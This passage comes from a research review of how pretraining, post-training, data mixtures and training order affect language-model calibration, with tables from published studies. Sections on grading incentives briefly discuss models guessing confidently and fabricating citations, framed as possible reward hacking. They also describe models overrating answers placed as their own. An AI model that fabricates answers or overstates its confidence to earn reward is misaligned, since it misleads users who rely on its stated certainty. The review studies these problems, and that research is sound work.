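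A single target reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. A range of targets reveals the confidence itself, and there is a neat connection here with the Brier score. Suppose a model has confidence c and answers whenever c is above the target. Average its score over all targets from 0 to 1, with weight 2(1 − t), and the result is

y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. That is a point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty, so a proper scoring rule comes out of nothing but decisions about when to answer. RLCR, a training method that later sections take up, also combines a reward for correctness with a Brier penalty.

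The incentive argument is hard to dispute as a statement about optimal test-taking, but it better explains why models fail to abstain than why they are overconfident. If the grader accepts hedged answers, a model that guesses "September 10" and adds that it is almost certainly wrong gets the same score as one that states the date flatly. Binary grading then rewards neither raising nor lowering stated confidence. It directly rewards false certainty only when the grader marks hedged answers as wrong.

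The argument applies directly to RLVR, where the checker supplies the reward. A model that abstains gets no reward, so training moves it toward guessing. Benchmarks affect models indirectly, through developers who choose data, rewards and checkpoints partly by looking at scores, and Kalai and colleagues don't measure how strong that influence is. They also cite evidence that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of false answer, so other pressures in post-training can push the opposite way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, keeps both the pretraining argument and the grading argument.

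*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related objection that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false answers without separating them empirically. A model may be unable to recall the fact, or training may have taught it not to abstain. The paper proposes separating these causes by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind, but the honest reply is different.

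It is also uncertain whether models respond to stated targets as the formula implies they should. *I-CALM* (2026) puts the payoffs in the prompt without changing the model, which can work only if the model already has a usable sense of its own confidence and acts on it. An alternative is to train on the targets, but a scoring rule with the right optimum is of limited use if training doesn't get the model there. Wu and colleagues tried this and reported that their method failed to produce distinct behavior at different targets, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which proposes a new training method meant to fix the problem.

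## Comparisons of released models before and after post-training

The best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, the base version of GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, which included RLHF, its ECE was about ten times worse, at 0.074. OpenAI also wrote that RLHF did not seem to change the model's capability significantly.

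An ECE of 0.074 looks small, but OpenAI's calibration plot covers the probabilities of all four options, and most studies count only the option that the model chose. Suppose a model with accuracy a gives 100% to one option and 0% to the other three. The options it is certain about make up a quarter of the total, and there its confidence is too high by 1 − a. On the other three quarters, its confidence is too low by (1 − a)/3. So

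ECE = ¼ × (1 − a) + ¾ × (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2

When ECE is computed over all four answer options, a model that is always certain and matches GPT-4's 86.4% accuracy on the full MMLU has an ECE of 0.068. OpenAI didn't give the accuracy on the subset used to measure calibration, but if that subset was about as hard as the full test, the post-trained model's ECE was close to this value.

Post-training also improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it did much better. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect a base model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, so a calibration plot for it would have been especially informative, but the report includes one only for MMLU.

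Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that their RLHF models also looked miscalibrated, but that adjusting a single temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each, and gives its answer 99.99% on the first and 99% on the second. These confidences differ by less than one percentage point, but the gap between the two options' logits is about 9.2 on the first question and 4.6 on the second. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 5 lowers the confidences to 86% and 71%.

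Temperature scaling can still work well on newer models. In one comparison in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), it cut ECE from 21.8% to 4.1%. However, fitting the temperature requires questions with known answers.

### Six pairs, with and without the chat template

A chat template divides text into user and assistant turns. Researchers usually apply one only to the post-trained model, which could account for some of the apparent damage. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of the template from the effect of post-training. They tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, each in three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model with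 its chat template. They measured confidence as the token probability of the answer letter.

With the prompt held fixed, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. About five sixths of the total increase in ECE therefore appeared without the template. The increase in ECE varied a lot between the six models.

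| Model | Condition | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base, plain prompt | 62.81% | 0.0664 | 0.1706 |
| | Post-trained, plain prompt | 68.77% | 0.1176 | 0.1890 |
| | Post-trained, chat template | 69.12% | 0.1666 | 0.2005 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Base, plain prompt | 49.47% | 0.0619 | 0.1971 |
| | Post-trained, plain prompt | 56.95% | 0.3835 | 0.3814 |
| | Post-trained, chat template | 58.14% | 0.4214 | 0.4161 |

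The Brier score got worse in all six pairs even though accuracy improved. Higher accuracy can hide a loss of calibration in this score, as in the worked example at the start, but it did not do so here. The hard-easy effect can't explain this result, since it predicts less overconfidence as accuracy rises.

Gemma 3 4B is close to the always-certain model. Its error rate is 0.4186, and its ECE and Brier score are both within 0.003 of that. Its Brier skill score falls from 0.21 to −0.71, so a user would do far better to ignore its confidence and assume every answer has a 58% chance of being right. Llama 3.1 8B's skill score falls from 0.27 to 0.06, so its confidence is still slightly useful.

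These calculations assume that the table scores only each model's top answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options, but under that method a model that is right 58% of the time can have a Brier score of at most about 0.35, and the table reports 0.4161. The numbers fit top-answer scoring. The comparison between base and post-trained models holds under either method, as long as they used the same one throughout.

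The design also lacks a test of the base models with a chat template, so the 2.7 points are the template's effect only on a model that has already learned to use it.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. Accuracy rose from 77.2% in the base model to 82.5% in the post-trained one, while ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.13 and the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.136. In a second pair of models, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 70.9% and ECE from 0.02 to 0.25.

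### The same answer, shown as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a post-trained model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They measured the model's confidence as P(True), as a stated percentage, and as a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

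When the answer appeared as the model's own, the six models' average confidence on MMLU was 16 points higher with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. Their average ECE was also higher, by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. With phrases, ECE was 44 points higher for Qwen3 30B but less than 3 points higher for Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so at least three of the four were wrong, and in most trials the "own" answer was one the model would not have given. A model that has learned that the assistant's turn holds its own best guess has some reason to rate an answer there more highly, but that inference fails in this setup. The average confidences in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. The prompts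 that asked for percentages also differed slightly in wording, with one referring to "your answer" and the other to "the answer".

The tests without listed options are therefore more informative. On an open-ended version of MMLU, confidence rose by an average of 7.5 points with P(True), 16.5 with percentages and 19.6 with phrases. The effect also appeared on grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, confidence on MMLU rose by 8 to 22 points, depending on the method. So the effect occurs even without listed options, although they may make it larger.

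Sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user, would have had the opposite effect, making them more confident in the user's answers. Users can get a better confidence estimate by pasting the model's answer into a new user message and asking about it there. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, this brings calibration to about the level of the base models, sometimes better, without changing the weights. If moving an answer from one turn to another can improve calibration that much, at least part of the miscalibration comes from how these models respond to a conversation, not from what they know about the answer.

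### When accuracy doesn't improve

On MMLU, post-training improved accuracy somewhat but worsened calibration. On harder questions, it can worsen calibration without improving accuracy. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) is mainly about merging the weights of base and post-trained models as a remedy, but it also compares seven such pairs on MMLU-Pro. The last column below is 1 minus the post-trained model's accuracy, which is the ECE the model would have if it were always certain.

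| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
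| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

After post-training, accuracy rose in three of the seven model pairs and fell in four, never by more than 3 points, while ECE rose in all seven, by at least 27 points. Changes in accuracy that small can't produce changes in ECE that large, so confidence must have changed. Hu and colleagues measured confidence on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that the Gemma models' mean confidence rose from around 40% before post-training to over 90% after.

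Gemma 3 4B and 27B are in both studies. On MMLU, with the chat template, the post-trained versions had ECEs of 0.42 and 0.25. On MMLU-Pro, they had ECEs of 0.64 and 0.48. All four ECEs are close to 1 minus accuracy because the models were nearly certain of their answers on both tests. The ECEs are higher on MMLU-Pro because the models got more of its questions wrong.

### A dispute over method

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared seven pairs of open models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They first scored each option by adding up the logits of all the tokens in its text. With this scoring, calibration improved after post-training in several cases, with ECE falling for OLMo-7B on HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) and Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU, among others.

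They then measured static calibration error (SCE), which uses the probabilities of all the options, whereas ECE uses only that of the chosen option. In the cases where ECE had fallen, SCE rose or barely changed. Options in MMLU often share most of their text, for example several masses that differ only in the exponent, so they next tried the probability of each option's least likely token as the confidence signal. SCE now fell in four cases, by between 1% and 6% of its earlier value. Finally, they used the probability of the option's letter, and calibration as measured by SCE got worse for every model on every test.

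Oh and Hwang conclude that post-training harms calibration under "stricter analysis conditions". Their final setup is preferable in some ways, because letters don't overlap and SCE uses more of the model's output. But they write that they settled on SCE because it had risen consistently, so they chose the method partly based on its result. The paper also reports no accuracies, so in the exceptional cases where ECE fell, a reader can't tell whether confidence improved or the models got more answers right.

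It seems safer to conclude only that post-training reliably makes a model overconfident about which answer letter to write, and that its effect on the probability of an option's full text is weaker and more mixed. The GPT-4 plot and the six MMLU pairs both use letter probabilities, where calibration worsens most consistently. Models that take images as well as text are another partial exception. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared several of them on nine sets of questions, before and after fine-tuning, and found no consistent change in calibration.

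### Stated confidence

If post-training distorts token probabilities, a user could instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that in post-trained models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability. They used commercial models available only through an interface, and Oh and Hwang object that this kept them from trying many ways of reading confidence from the logits.

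The 2026 results look much worse for stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that in all six pairs, the base model had a lower ECE than its post-trained version with all three ways of asking, with or without the chat template. For Llama 3.1 8B with the template, the ECE of stated percentages was 0.51, three times that of its letter probabilities.

That last comparison is unfair to stated confidence, because the percentages cover all four options, including the ones the model would have rejected, and only a quarter of the options are right. A model that gave every option 90% would have an ECE of 0.65 on this test, whatever its accuracy. If it were scored only on the answers it chose, and 80% of those were right, its ECE would be 0.10. Tian and colleagues compared two signals within a post-trained model, while the six pairs compare one signal before and after post-training. A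 post-trained model's stated confidence could be better calibrated than its token probabilities and still worse calibrated than its base model's stated confidence.

It is less clear whether stated confidence is still the better signal in newer models, since Kim and Kang's results show that this can depend on the prompt. It seems unwise to assume the 2023 finding holds for a new model without testing it.

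The calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam also come from stated confidence and should be read with the same care. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of 90 points at 10% accuracy, but only 30 points at 70% accuracy. The difference between a model's error and 1 minus its accuracy is therefore more useful than the error alone. For example, if a model is right 10% of the time and overconfident at every level, an error of 60 points means that it states about 70% confidence on average, which is far too high but short of certainty. The test can't show what post-training changed unless someone also runs it on the base models.

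### Does the information survive?

Post-training might destroy a model's information about which answers are right, or it might only change how that information appears in the output. A user can correct for the change only if the information is still there. Temperature scaling and moving the answer to the user's turn both succeed in correcting for it, which suggests that the information survives post-training.

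Researchers can look more directly with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to detect some property. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) includes a task in which probes distinguish true factual statements from false ones. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the answer, such as whether a man served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. Wu and Wei measured probe error as 1 minus AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect.

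They ran this test on OLMo-3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. With a million labelled statements, probe error fell from 0.111 in the 7B base model to 0.096 after post-training, and from 0.072 to 0.062 in the 32B model. The SFT, DPO and final checkpoints were within 0.002 of each other, so the gain was already present after SFT. With only a thousand labels, error in the 7B model fell further, from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16.

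Wu and Wei also compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, the post-trained model's probe error was between 0.60 and 0.87 times that of its base model at every size. Three of those sizes are in the MMLU-Pro table above, where post-training raised ECE from around 0.05 to between 0.33 and 0.47. At these three sizes, post-training made the models' output confidence much less reliable, but probes could more easily tell true statements from false ones using the models' activations.

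This is good evidence that post-training doesn't wipe out factual knowledge, but it doesn't quite answer the question. The probes classified statements that the researchers supplied, not the models' own answers. A model could separate true statements from false ones in general and still have no signal about its own errors, since those are presumably the cases where its knowledge fails. The gain may also come partly from the format. The probe used activations from the last token of a chat template, just before the assistant would reply. A post-trained model has learned to collect the information for its reply at that point, and a base model may not have.

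*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows that output accuracy and probe accuracy can change separately. Its probes read information the model has to track within a prompt, rather than factual knowledge. In OLMo-2-7B, SFT reduced recall failures from 194 to 58 out of 400 and raised probe accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953, and neither changed much in the later stages. But in an OLMo-3 model that went through 2,400 steps of GRPO on code, recall on a harder version of the task fell from 0.59 to 0.51, while a probe could still read the information from the model's activations, with no clear trend in accuracy. The paper warns that the lack of a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant.

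The results favor the view that post-training distorts a model's confidence signal rather than destroying it, at least for factual questions. They lack a simple measurement, the AUROC of each model's confidence in its own answers to the same questions before and after post-training.

### What changes between two checkpoints

A post-trained model differs from its base model in its training data, training objective and conversation format, and each of these has often changed over several rounds of training. Comparing the two models shows the total effect of post-training but doesn't show which step was responsible.

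In the MMLU study with the chat template, dividing each post-trained model's ECE by 1 minus its accuracy shows how close the model is to constant certainty, which would give a ratio of 1. The ratio is 0.54 and 0.53 for the two Llama models, 0.89 and 0.82 for the two Qwen3 models, and 1.01 and 0.96 for the two Gemma models. The larger model in each pair has the lower ECE, but relative to its errors it is almost as overconfident as the smaller one. The ratio varies mostly with which company trained the model. Oh and Hwang found a similar pattern when they ranked their models by increase in SCE: OLMo-7B came first and Qwen2-72B last on every test. They attribute the stable ranking to each developer's data and algorithms.

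That is plausible, but the companies differ in nearly everything, and they don't publish versions of a model with only one part of the training changed. The cause may be that reward models favor confident answers, but the Gemma and Llama results can't confirm this or rule it out. Checkpoints from each stage, like OLMo's, help narrow down the cause but don't identify it. SFT produced the largest change in both probe studies, but it was also the first stage after pretraining, so any later stage had less left to change. Each stage also changes the data and the objective together. Identifying the cause requires training runs that start from the same checkpoint and differ in only one respect.

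## Controlled experiments on training data and its order

Very few controlled experiments vary a language model's pretraining mixture and measure both accuracy and calibration. Pretraining is expensive, and researchers who compare mixtures usually judge them by validation loss or benchmark accuracy. Most of the usable evidence comes from fine-tuning, where a run is cheap enough to repeat with different data.

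### Pretraining mixtures

Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, asked models to rate the distress in Reddit posts as none, mild, or moderate and above, and compared the ratings with those of people from the communities where the posts appeared. In an appendix, they probed a 1B-parameter model from DataDecide, a collection of models pretrained on deliberately varied data mixtures. Leaving out code, mathematics, Reddit posts or FLAN-style data (tasks written as instructions) changed how the model used the severity scale. They also report drops in macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each label equal weight.

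The paper uses "miscalibration" for errors on this scale, meaning that a model rates posts as more or less severe than people do. ECE measures how closely a model's confidence in its ratings matches its accuracy. A model that labels every post "moderate and above" with 40% confidence, and is right about 40% of them, has an ECE of zero despite its strong bias toward high ratings. A model that uses the three labels exactly as often as people do can still be certain of every rating and wrong about half of them. The probe did not record confidence, so it shows only that the mixture can change which errors a model makes.

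*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) measured ECE in models pretrained on text from artificial grammars, with or without added metadata. ECE fell during training in both cases, and the metadata made no significant difference. The comparison is clean, but it uses toy languages, and adding metadata is a much smaller change than removing all the code from a corpus.

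### Calibration over the course of pretraining

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) compared models' average entropy with their average cross-entropy over about two million tokens per checkpoint. Entropy is the log loss a model would get if its own probabilities were correct, and cross-entropy is the log loss it actually got. The two averages were equal at the end of pretraining in eight Pythia models, from 70M to 12B parameters, and in OLMo 2 models from 1B to 32B.

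This equality is a weak form of calibration. If we multiply all of a model's logits by a number b, the slope of the average log loss at b = 1 is

slope = mean cross-entropy − mean entropy

When the model's cross-entropy equals its entropy, the slope is zero. Because the loss is convex in b, no other value of b gives a lower loss, so temperature scaling would not reduce it. An overconfident model would have a cross-entropy above its entropy, and a higher temperature would lower its loss.

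OLMo 2's pretraining had two stages, a long one on mostly web text and a short one on a smaller, higher-quality mixture. The equality held after each stage on that stage's mixture, so this kind of calibration seems to follow the data the model saw last. These measurements don't show whether the final models were still calibrated on the first-stage web text. An average over all tokens can also hide overconfidence on hard questions if the model is underconfident elsewhere.

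*Phases of Uncertainty* (Durai, 2025) reports that GPT-2 models trained from several random seeds all went through the same phases. They began cautious and fairly well calibrated, but later their confidence rose while their calibration got worse, especially on data unlike the training text. Durai concludes that the final checkpoint isn't always the most reliable one to deploy.

Early in training, though, a model can be nearly calibrated and almost useless if it has learned only how common each word is and gives those frequencies as its probabilities in every context. The later deterioration is harder to reconcile with the results for OLMo 2 and Pythia. The results may differ because those models' calibration was measured on their own training mixtures, while Durai found the largest problem under distribution shift. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts calibration only on questions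 like those in the training text.

Repeated data could be another reason, at least for small corpora. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) trained models repeatedly on fixed subsets of FineWeb, a web-text corpus. Validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs (passes through the data) and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached the minimum sooner. The paper measured loss, and log loss can rise because of worse predictions as well as worse calibration. But Guo and colleagues' image classifier became overconfident during such a rise, so it would be worth measuring ECE before and after the minimum.

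### Does confidence follow new knowledge?

A model gains and loses facts as it trains, and a confidence method that worked on an early checkpoint may not reflect those changes. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this on pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and 32B and of Marin 8B, another open model. For OLMo 3, they used checkpoints from 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through pretraining to train small adapters that state the model's confidence, then tested the adapters on checkpoints from 40% to 100%. They also tested a confidence measure that needs no training, agreement among the model's likely answers. For comparison, they trained "oracle" adapters on the later checkpoints.

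An ordinary test can't show whether a model's confidence depends on what it knows. Models tend to know common facts at every checkpoint and obscure ones at none, so a method of estimating confidence that only recognizes easy questions will score well at every checkpoint. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues therefore built contrast sets of questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another incorrectly. Both checkpoints get the same question, so its difficulty doesn't indicate which one was right.

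On Jeopardy trivia questions, agreement among Marin 8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set, almost the same as the oracle's 0.890. On the contrast set, its AUROC was 0.760 and the oracle's was 0.825. Even the lower score has to be compared with a baseline, because later checkpoints usually answer more questions correctly. On Marin 8B's contrast set for TriviaQA, a rule that always favors the later checkpoint, regardless of the question, had an AUROC of 0.783. To control for this, the researchers added a measure that gives equal weight to facts gained and facts lost, on which the rule scores zero.

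Training a single adapter on several checkpoints improved results on the contrast sets. Without the contrast sets, a developer could see accuracy rise and AUROC hold steady after further training, and miss that confidence hadn't been updated for the facts that changed.

### Synthetic and repeated data in fine-tuning

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, are among the few to vary a data mixture and report both outcomes, though they did so in fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned Pythia models on ordinary task data, then had each model write new examples, and fine-tuned it again on mixtures with 0% to 50% of this synthetic data. They didn't filter out wrong answers. For some mixtures they repeated the cycle. These are their results for Pythia-6.9B on GSM8K with 30% synthetic data:

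| Stage | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| After round 1 | 23.8% | 0.14 |
| After round 2 | 21.3% | 0.21 |
| After round 3 | 18.9% | 0.28 |

In the first round, ECE rose by three quarters while accuracy barely changed. Du and colleagues present rising ECE as an early warning that accuracy is about to fall.

The first-round accuracy of 23.8% is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives 19.3% for the same model, test, round and share of synthetic data, and marks the fall from 24.1% as statistically significant. It also reports that mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 5 percentage points at baseline and 11 after the first round. Mean confidence therefore rose from about 29% to 35% if first-round accuracy was 23.8%, but only to about 30% if it was 19.3%. In the second case, the model became more overconfident mainly because it got more questions wrong, so there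 was no early warning, at least in this condition.

The way Du and colleagues sampled the synthetic data is still a reason to expect it to raise confidence. They used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely answers more likely, and nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely options needed to reach a total probability of 90%. In the earlier example of three answers that are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a calibrated model sampled with these settings never produces the third answer and gives the first 70% of the time. If it is then trained to minimize log loss on this output, it learns to be 70% confident in an answer that is right 60% of the time. Du and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which wrong patterns from the synthetic data build up before they are strong enough to change the model's answers. Both mechanisms could contribute.

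Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, made calibration worse on purpose. Kalai and Vempala's theory gives a lower bound on how often a calibrated model makes up rare facts, and the bound falls as miscalibration grows. To test this, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small models on invented biographies, repeating a few of the examples. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each in the last third of T5-Small's training, miscalibration rose and the rate of false statements in free generation fell by about 40%. Accuracy on prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed roughly the same, but it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

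The study's miscalibration measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to whole statements with how often those statements occur in the true distribution. It is therefore the same kind of measure as the δ in Kalai and colleagues' bound, unlike ECE or other measures of calibration on the answers a model gives. The result is good evidence that repeating data changes what a model makes up, but weak evidence about whether a user could trust the model's confidence.

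### Facts the model already knows

In the most detailed experiment on training data, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025, *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*) found that fine-tuning a model on facts it already knows makes it overconfident, while fine-tuning on new facts improves its calibration.

The researchers first sorted training questions by whether the model knew the answers. The model answered each question under ten prompts, each with four worked examples, and then again with random sampling. A question counted as known if the model's most likely answer was right under every prompt, and as unknown if the model never got it right. They left out the rest. They built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each. The share of known questions in the sets ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

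Accuracy showed no regular pattern across the six sets, but calibration got worse as the share of known questions grew, on OpenBookQA and on two other tests. Raising the share from zero to one fifth was enough to worsen calibration. The researchers saw the same trend in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on medical questions with free-form answers, and when they updated all of Llama 3 8B's weights instead of using LoRA.

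In the model trained only on known questions, test accuracy leveled off at about step 200, but confidence kept rising until it averaged over 85% on wrong answers as well as right ones. In the model trained only on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. At step 600, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence was 0.77 for the model trained on known questions and 0.85 for the one trained on unknown questions. Training on known questions therefore hurt discrimination too, and temperature scaling can't be expected to repair that loss.

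Wang, Shi and colleagues attribute this to how closely known data match what the model learned in pretraining, which lets confidence rise quickly. Their selection of questions suggests a simpler explanation. The model already answers every question in the all-known set correctly, so calibrated confidence on that set is 100%, and log loss pushes the model toward it. The test includes questions that the model gets wrong, but the all-known set contains none. In the all-unknown set, the model starts out wrong on every question, so the loss penalizes confidence in its first guess.

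If this account is correct, the damage comes from removing the model's mistakes from its training data, and familiarity matters only because known questions are ones the model gets right. The experiment can't separate familiarity from correctness, since it defines a known question as one the model answers correctly. The difference matters in practice because a developer who fine-tunes a model only on problems it already solves might unintentionally cause the same overconfidence.

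Adding new facts as a remedy has a drawback. As the paper notes, Gekhman and colleagues found that new knowledge in fine-tuning can encourage false answers. Deleting known questions doesn't reliably work either, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, a harder science test, but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

The proposed remedy, CogCalib, trains on all the questions with ordinary log loss, but for known questions it adds a term that holds confidence down. One such term is label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right answer to the others. CogCalib classes a question as known if the model's loss on the reference answer is below a threshold, which it updates during training. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B with label smoothing, with ECE in percentage points.

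| Test | Accuracy, ordinary SFT | Accuracy, CogCalib | ECE, ordinary SFT | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 85.6% | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% | 81.6% | 16.5 | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| Winogrande, small | 78.0% | 80.1% | 20.5 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| Winogrande, medium | 84.5% | 84.5% | 14.8 | 11.5 | 4.1 |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 90.2% | 9.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

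Accuracy stayed the same or improved on all five tests, while expected calibration error (ECE) fell by more than half. Accuracy fell when the researchers applied the extra term to all questions or to a random selection of the same size, which supports treating known questions separately.

Some of the supporting results are less solid. Temperature scaling removed only 12% to 25% of the ECE, which is little for a method fitted on questions from the same dataset, so CogCalib may have been compared with a weak baseline. One version of CogCalib, which rewards spread-out probabilities, had an ECE of 7.2 on ARC-Challenge at the chosen strength but over 15 at the three others tried, which is worse than temperature scaling. This conflicts with the paper's description of CogCalib as robust to its settings. The paper also prints identical figures for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on tests outside the training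 domain. This is presumably a copying error, but it leaves one fewer model to support the claim that the benefits carry over to other domains.

### Longer fine-tuning

Confidence can also grow faster than accuracy on ordinary data, where the questions aren't selected by what the model knows. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge and found that ECE reached its lowest point early, then rose while accuracy improved only marginally. Two image classifiers showed the same pattern.

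To see which predictions changed in one of the image classifiers, Xie and colleagues divided the pictures by how confident the model had been when it was best calibrated. Confidence stayed high for the confident group and kept rising for the uncertain group until the two were close, so the model lost much of the distinction between them. This is worse than a uniform rise, which temperature scaling could undo. Results from an image classifier are only suggestive about language models, though. Their remedy is to save the early model and penalize later versions for moving away from its probabilities.

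*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found a less regular pattern. Calibration got worse between the first and last epochs of fine-tuning in just over half of the comparisons (110 of 216), and only two of those changes were statistically significant. Individual runs were erratic, and in ten-epoch runs the score could drop by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next.

That score, the prediction rejection ratio, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates errors from correct answers. Like AUROC, it can stay the same while ECE rises, so both studies could be right. A comparison that starts after the first epoch would also miss any damage done during that epoch.

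### The order of examples

An experiment on order gives the model the same examples in a different sequence. A sequence arranged by difficulty, usually from easy to hard, is called a curriculum. Recent studies of curricula report mostly accuracy or loss, and they show that order can affect both. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that three curricula had used up to their best checkpoints, shuffled it and retrained the model. Training on the shuffled data gave worse performance than training on the ordered data, so the curricula's benefit didn't come only from their choice of examples. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports gains over random order of up to 12.4 points for one type of model and 4.6 for another, but neither this result nor the previous one measures confidence.

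In pretraining, the order of the data is hard to separate from its mixture. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models of 14M to 1B parameters on the same text, sorted by linguistic measures such as word frequency. They tracked accuracy and training stability. The curricula made training more stable in the smallest models and made less difference in larger ones. But sorting by word frequency also put much of the code early, medical abstracts near the middle and much of the web text late. If calibration follows the most recent mixture, as the OLMo 2 results hint, a curriculum could affect calibration through the kind of text that comes last, regardless of how difficult the examples are.

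Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, avoided most of this problem by fine-tuning three base models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems and changing only the order. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.5% on GSM8K after training in random order, 70.9% when the problems with the most reasoning steps came first, and 60.4% when those with the fewest came first. On the harder MATH test, starting with the fewest steps did slightly better than starting with the most (21.9% against 20.3%), but with 512 test problems that difference is well within sampling error.

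They also found that easy-to-hard order made models more cautious and hard-to-easy order made them more confident. Their confidence indicators, such as the gap between the two most likely tokens, don't measure whether the answer is right. Starting with the longest problems might have raised both confidence and accuracy on GSM8K, and an order that does so could leave calibration unchanged or even improve it.

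Miao and Kearns tracked a form of miscalibration while varying when examples were repeated during fine-tuning. In two T5 models, late repetition reduced false statements, while early repetition made no difference to the final rate. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, early repetition reduced false statements by 8% to 10%, and late repetition increased them. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. The reversal is in the rate of false statements, so it doesn't establish that order alone changes calibration. Miao and Kearns attribute the reversal to architecture, since T5 processes its input in both directions and GPT-2 only from left to right. But the two families also differ in their pretraining data, and two models from each are too few to tell which difference matters.

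## Controlled experiments on instruction tuning and preference training

To find out which post-training stage changes calibration, researchers have to start from one model and apply the stages one at a time. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) were the first to track calibration from pretraining through RLHF. They found that pretraining improved it, instruction tuning harmed it, and RLHF left it roughly unchanged. Some later experiments found almost the opposite, with SFT harmless and preference training harmful. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in training data and in the confidence signal measured.

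### From pretraining to RLHF

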